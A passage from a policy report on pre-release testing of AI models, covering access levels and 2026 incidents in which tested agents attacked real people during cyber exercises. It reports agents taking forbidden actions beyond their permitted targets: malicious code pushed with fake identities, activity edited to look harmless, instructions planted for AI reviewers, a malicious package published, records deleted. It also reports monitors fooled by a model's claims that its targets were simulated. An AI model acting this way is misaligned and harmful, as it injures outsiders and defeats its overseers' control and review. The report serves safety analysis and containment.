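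The researchers then combine the dimensions into three levels, which match their readings of the EU Code's three standards. The levels range from black-box access at level 1 to white-box access at level 3, and each includes the model access from the levels below. Levels 1 and 2 require at least 20 business days, and level 3 requires more.

A label for depth of access indicates how far testers could look inside a model, but not whether the model would refuse their requests. The scheme counts helpful-only models as black-box access, so the label "black-box" fits both a helpful-only model and the protected product, which could have scored 70 and 14 per cent respectively in the Heron example.

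An access level number may not show whether testers had a helpful-only version of the model. Charnock and colleagues list helpful-only versions among the access at level 1, so strictly every level includes one. Testers with deep access to a model that still refused, and no helpful-only version, would not reach even level 1. A developer might still call this level 2 because the testers could fine-tune the model. The public could not then tell from the number that the model still refused requests, which is the most important fact for a test of dangerous abilities unless the testers had used fine-tuning to remove the refusals.

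### The scheme applied to Claude Sonnet 4.5

UK AISI's September 2025 test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows how the scheme works. The last column draws on Charnock and colleagues and the Future of Life Institute.

| Dimension | What level 1 includes | What they report about the test |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Black-box access before release, checkpoints, helpful-only versions, the chain of thought, and classifiers that testers can switch off | An early snapshot, with no statement of which safeguards were on |
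| Information | The system prompt, outlines of the training data, statements about internal tests, and details of safeguards | Nothing specific to this test |
| Time | At least 20 business days | Less than a week |

The test was too short to meet level 1, since less than a week is at most five business days, a quarter of the minimum. These accounts don't give enough detail to rate the other two dimensions. Still, a press release could truthfully have said that UK AISI tested the model before release.

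The scheme is for evaluations of dangerous capabilities, but UK AISI was looking for signs of misalignment. The rating should therefore not count too heavily against this test, although more time would still have helped.

UK AISI had much better access for other work that year than for its test of Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues cite the classifier versions and safeguard details that Anthropic and OpenAI gave to government testers as examples of level 2 access. If Anthropic had described all of UK AISI's access as "level 2", readers would have overestimated the access it had for the Sonnet 4.5 test. Each rating therefore needs to apply to one test of one model.

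The scheme also does not record who approved publication. Charnock and colleagues discuss nondisclosure agreements as a way to protect companies' secrets, but publication rights are not one of the scheme's three dimensions. Two tests could get the same ratings even if one institute was free to publish its findings and the other needed the developer's permission.

A short description would be more useful than a number. For the thorough test of Heron, it could read: "The institute tested a helpful-only version of the launch checkpoint for 25 business days, with classifiers off and fine-tuning allowed, and decided for itself what to publish." This reveals no test questions, weaknesses or trade secrets, and a developer or an institute could include it in any system card or report.

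## What can go wrong when testers run models without safeguards, and how is it managed?

Giving testers a model without safeguards creates four main risks. Someone could steal or leak the model, a member of the testing team could misuse it, details of the safeguards could reach attackers, or the model could do harm during the test. The incidents that developers and testers disclosed in the summer of 2026 all involved models acting against real people or systems during tests.

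Theft of the weights is less of a worry when testers use the model through the developer's API, but test records are harder to protect. A transcript of a helpful-only model correctly answering questions about dangerous viruses stays useful to a criminal long after the developer closes the tester's account.

Misuse by an insider is hard to spot because a tester's job is to ask the model for dangerous things. Guarding against it depends more on vetting and access logs when the developer has suspended account bans, as OpenAI did for UK AISI.

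If details of the safeguards leaked, such as the list of known weaknesses that Anthropic gave both institutes, they could help people attack the public product immediately, without needing stolen weights. A developer can repair the damage, but doing so may be slow if it has to redesign the safeguards.

### The July 2026 incident at UK AISI

In late July 2026, UK AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. It ran seven models on them a total of 122 times, according to its *Incident Report*, published on 4 August. OpenAI (2026) describes the task as breaking into three connected simulated environments and retrieving a hidden piece of text. The prompt listed the networks the agents were allowed to attack and several systems they were not allowed to attack.

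UK AISI ran the agents on virtual machines that separated them from its other systems. As was standard in its cyber tests, it gave the agents internet access so they could download tools, as a human attacker would, and it switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. The models were probably not helpful-only versions, since UK AISI refers to their alignment training, which teaches a model to act as its developer intends.

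In 10 of the runs, an agent took unauthorised action on the live internet against real people or organisations. UK AISI counted 19 such actions.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions | Unauthorised actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Even GPT-5.6 Sol's rate would be a problem for a tester who repeats a task many times. If each run independently had a 1 in 35 chance of going wrong, the chance that at least one of 50 runs would go wrong is 1 − (34/35)^50, or about 77 per cent.

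A single Mythos 5 agent took most of the actions in one sustained effort. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the agent first tried permitted methods and failed. It then concluded that its target obtained software from GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and chose a project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. It submitted a change containing malicious code and used several fake identities to press the maintainer to approve it.

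When an outside developer warned that the code was malicious, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and tried to add the code again. The maintainer never approved it. XenoSpectrum reports that the run ended when the agent reached the limit on how much text it could process. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026).

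Anthropic also examined the eight other Mythos 5 runs with unauthorised actions. XenoSpectrum reports that the model tried to plant instructions for AI systems that might review its code in five of them, and repeatedly tried to guess the evaluation computer's password in six. UK AISI says that no agent tried to attack the institute's systems or break out of the sandbox, the sealed environment around the test. Both accounts can be true if the evaluation computer was the agent's own virtual machine.

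GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions were less serious. It reused a GitHub access key that another developer's agent had left in public, and registered accounts with outside services. It also exposed a server holding attack code to the internet, but the set-up didn't work, and OpenAI says there is no evidence that any real system contacted it.

The reused key shows that the runs were not fully separate. UK AISI found that one agent had left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used them. Separate virtual machines could not prevent this because every agent could read and write on GitHub.

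On the morning of 28 July, UK AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. The evaluation team began reviewing the activity within minutes. Within an hour of the alert, UK AISI had ended all the runs and isolated the machines. It also disabled internal access to its most capable models.

The unauthorised behaviour had started on 25 July, so some of it went unnoticed for up to three days. The alert came from general network monitoring, not from anything built to watch the evaluation. If the agent had not used Tor, the institute might well have learned of the attack from GitHub or the maintainer.

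UK AISI worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind and to notify the users the agents had contacted. It told OpenAI on 3 August, six days after the alert. Its investigations found no resulting real-world harm, although some actions had a limited effect outside the test. UK AISI credits human reviewers and ordinary security practice, and says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow.

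### Did the missing safeguards cause it?

Access to the open internet made the attacks on outsiders possible, incomplete instructions made them more likely, and Mythos 5 was much more likely than most other models to carry them out. Switching off the classifiers also removed a barrier, but the evidence does not show that this was the main cause.

No published experiment repeats the July test with the classifiers on. The closest evidence is Anthropic's assessment of similar incidents at a private testing company, which found that Fable 5's cyber classifiers would have blocked the three main ones. The classifiers would probably have interrupted some of the July activity too, but they might have been less effective against the fake identities and the messages to the maintainer, which resemble fraud more than hacking.

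A classifier strict enough to protect outsiders could also have ruined the test, because breaking into a practice network looks much like breaking into a real one.

The agents could reach outsiders only because they had an internet connection. UK AISI had judged this risk acceptable with earlier models and admits that it did not reassess it quickly enough as capabilities advanced. It could have given the agents the tools they needed without letting them open accounts or send messages.

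The instructions named the permitted targets but did not say how agents could use the internet. According to the institute's technical report, quoted in *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026), nobody had told the agents to avoid social engineering (manipulating people) or to be careful around real humans. Social engineering is a recognised part of hacking, so an agent could have taken this omission as permission. That interpretation is harder to defend for an attack on a stranger whose project was not on the list of targets.

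Some prompts also prohibited using the network that the intended solution required. XenoSpectrum reports that in 7 of 10 Mythos 5 runs with this fault, the model tried to attack the forbidden network anyway. UK AISI suggests that an impossible task may make a model more likely to break rules, but it also saw unauthorised behaviour in runs where the agent had what it needed to solve the task properly.

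### Replaying the attack

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at UK AISI (2026) tested how much it would have helped to give Mythos 5 clearer information. They returned the model to the point just before it submitted the malicious code, when it was working from a summary of its earlier progress because the full record was too long. They added up to 16 pieces of information to the summary, stating or suggesting that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test and that the internet was real. Then they let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with a simulator producing the responses so that nothing reached the internet.

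The researchers also asked the model about the maintainer and the scope of the test. After about four additions, it answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But with all 16 additions, it attacked in every sample. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

A direct prohibition cut the attack rate from 100 to 12 per cent. This suggests that a plain rule in the original instructions might have prevented much of what happened in July. The effect could have been larger in July, since testers normally put such rules in the prompt rather than in a summary of past work. But a tester could not responsibly leave a model on the open internet if it ignored the rule 12 per cent of the time.

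The researchers then built 100 simulated hacking challenges to test whether other models behaved the same way. Each challenge had a permitted target, and the summary described failed attempts to solve it. The table shows how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, as a share of samples, and the main reason in its written reasoning when it did not.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not going ahead |
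|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The researchers switched off the cyber classifiers for all eight models, so the classifiers cannot be why one model attacked in 60 per cent of samples and another in none. That difference is the best evidence that the model's own conduct mattered in July. GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack, mainly because it predicted that the attack would fail, so it might behave worse where attacking is easier.

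Mythos 5 often justified its attacks by stating that the people it targeted were simulated. One common argument was that a project's maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file for AI coding assistants, but a human programmer who uses such assistants would have the same file. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 types of invalid argument, and every invalid argument they observed supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 produced these arguments more often than any other model tested, including less capable ones, so a lack of ability probably does not explain them.

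The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded models too strongly for completing tasks. They say their evidence for that cause is indirect because they don't know how the developers trained the models. A model's written reasoning may also not reflect what drives its behaviour.

The low attack rates for newer Claude models are hard to interpret. Mythos 5 said it might be in an alignment test in only 2 per cent of samples, while later Claude models did so much more often, and this generally led them not to attack. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic suggests better alignment training may have contributed to the improvement, but UK AISI cannot rule out that the models behaved well because they recognised a test.

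Anthropic's own experiments give another reason for caution. When Anthropic recreated a different incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so about 30 per cent of the time. In UK AISI's scenarios, those two newer models tried to deliver malicious code in 1 per cent of samples or fewer. The behaviour evidently depends heavily on the situation, so a low rate in one set of scenarios is weak evidence of a low rate in another.

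The 32 per cent figure for GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, may overstate what the model would do to real people, because it correctly stated in 89 per cent of samples that its tools' responses were fabricated. The attacks were still outside its assigned task.

### When the internet was on by mistake

The security company Irregular meant to keep its hacking exercises off the internet when it tested OpenAI's models. OpenAI says Irregular told the models they had no internet connection, but a misconfiguration gave them one. In one exercise, the target's made-up name happened to match a real web address. The model broke into the website at that address through a basic weakness, then found and used credentials to operate it.

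Irregular reported the incident to OpenAI on 29 July, the day after UK AISI's alert. It paused the evaluations and notified those affected. By 4 August it had found no effects beyond the website's own data, though its audit was continuing. It also said that models from other developers had been involved in related incidents in the same environment.

Anthropic disclosed three such incidents on 30 July and a fourth later. All four involved the same kind of fault and occurred in exercises built by one partner, probably Irregular. In the most serious, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library where programmers get most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a real security company's database. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 downloaded user data in bulk from a real company and deleted records.

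These accidents did more damage than the test in which UK AISI deliberately left internet access on. The models' behaviour was also more excusable, because their instructions said they were offline. Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misbehaviour by the models. After further study, it concluded that Mythos 5 had ignored considerable evidence that its surroundings were real, and it was no longer confident about what the model had believed.

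The fourth incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and took place in January 2026, but Anthropic did not find it until August. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed a set from runs that also had internet access. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no further case of similar or worse severity.

The cyber safeguards were off in all these tests. Anthropic believes that its partner's incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. On that account, the failed isolation was more to blame than the missing classifiers, though the models' behavior was also at fault.

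### Protections, from access to shutdown

The first decision is where the model runs. If the developer hosts it, the weights are protected against theft and the developer can cut off a stolen account. But an agent can still cause harm during the test, because it acts through the tester's computers and network. The developer could monitor the test, but it would then be watching a government test of its own product and could learn the questions.

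On-site or classified testing protects the questions better. Testers work in a secure facility, and only cleared staff see the results, as CAISI's agreements with some developers allow. But the work is slower, and fewer people can check it. If the developer has to install the weights in the government's facility, that also creates another copy to guard.

Need-to-know rules limit who can read the most sensitive material. In the July investigation, a few researchers at UK AISI and Anthropic could read the full transcripts, while a larger group saw versions with sensitive details removed. UK AISI is also giving METR access for an independent review. A similar arrangement could work for helpful-only models, where most staff would see scores and only a few would see the dangerous answers.

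The test environment should limit what the agent can reach. UK AISI is building network controls that can allow some connections and block others, and says testers will have to justify internet access. *Securing AI testing environments* (2026), Australian government guidance for tests that include models with reduced safeguards, advises limiting an agent's permissions and giving it short-lived credentials that operators can quickly revoke. It also warns against relying only on prompts or the model's own safeguards.

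Someone also has to check that the controls work before the test begins. A simple attempt to reach an outside website from inside Irregular's environment would probably have exposed its fault. The task needs checking too, because UK AISI's faulty prompts left some agents with no permitted solution. The institute now plans extra checks that agents can use the intended solution.

Monitoring during the test can catch what isolation misses, but a monitor that relies on the model's reasoning may fail. Anthropic's new monitors, which read the model's reasoning after the event, missed the PyPI incident because they treated Mythos 5's claims about a simulation as true. Its live monitors, which can block an action as it happens, caught such behaviour reliably. Reasoning may also be unavailable. UK AISI found that many of GPT-6 Astra's reasoning summaries were missing. Monitors can watch for new accounts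 or unexpected connections without relying on the model's explanation of them.

Finally, testers need to write down before the test which events will end it. These stop conditions could include a connection to any address outside the range. The Australian guidance recommends rehearsing an emergency shutdown. At UK AISI, up to three days passed before the alert, and shutting down the runs then took less than an hour, so faster detection would have helped more than a faster shutdown.

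### What changed after July

UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. On 1 October, it announced that it could resume most of its evaluation work after tightening internet controls, adding real-time monitoring and reassessing how it designs tests (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). The National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's cyber defence agency, helped with the changes. Open internet access is no longer standard in UK AISI's cyber tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

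The pause lasted about two months, a long time when developers release new models every few weeks. UK AISI still tested GPT-6 Astra during that time. It also searched its old transcripts for similar behaviour, and had scanned about 40,000 of them when iTnews published *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

Anthropic set requirements that outside partners must meet before they run its unreleased models without cyber safeguards. OpenAI said it would review how it handles requests for internet access or lowered safeguards, and how quickly testers must report an incident. Irregular is writing a paper on containment for other testers to use.

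### Narrower access or better containment

OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI have all responded by tightening the conditions of access, and OpenAI says it wants to preserve rigorous independent testing. There is still a reasonable case for giving fewer organisations access to models without safeguards, because each extra tester could misconfigure a network or mishandle a transcript. A government institute and a specialist security company both lost control of agents in the same month, and less experienced testers would probably do no better.

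Developers make such mistakes too. In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test, though OpenAI treats that attack as separate from the incidents at its outside testers. Moving all the dangerous tests inside the companies would leave fewer places where things can go wrong, but it would also remove people who might notice problems. Anthropic admits that its own checks before release did not warn it of misalignment as severe as Mythos 5 displayed.

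Government testers also bring knowledge that companies lack. UK AISI argued in 2024 that state bodies can draw on national security expertise. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in tests before release. That record is a reason to fix the containment rather than end the access, but the institute depends on companies' goodwill and could lose it if there are many more incidents like July's.

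Containment also makes tests less realistic. On an isolated network, a model may score too low because it lacks tools a real attacker would download. Testers can reduce this problem by copying software and websites into the network. But a capable model may notice the imitation, as GPT-6 Astra usually did, which makes its behaviour harder to interpret. This matters more for tests of behaviour than of capability.

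It is better to restrict dangerous combinations of conditions than to restrict access to the model itself. A helpful-only model that answers written biology questions through an API, with no tools, cannot attack anyone during the test, so the main concern is who reads the answers. A long hacking exercise with the classifiers off needs strict isolation and live monitoring, even if the model is still trained to refuse harmful requests. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says that test environments must prevent harm from models "regardless of whether they behave as expected".

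Narrowing government access would also leave other users' access unchanged. UK AISI says the configurations it tested are not commercially available, but iTnews points out that Anthropic supplies Mythos 5 to invited organisations without Fable 5's extra classifiers. Those customers use the model for defensive work, where it may have access to real networks. If the government stopped testing the model in this form, these customers could be the first to find out how it behaves when a task is too hard.
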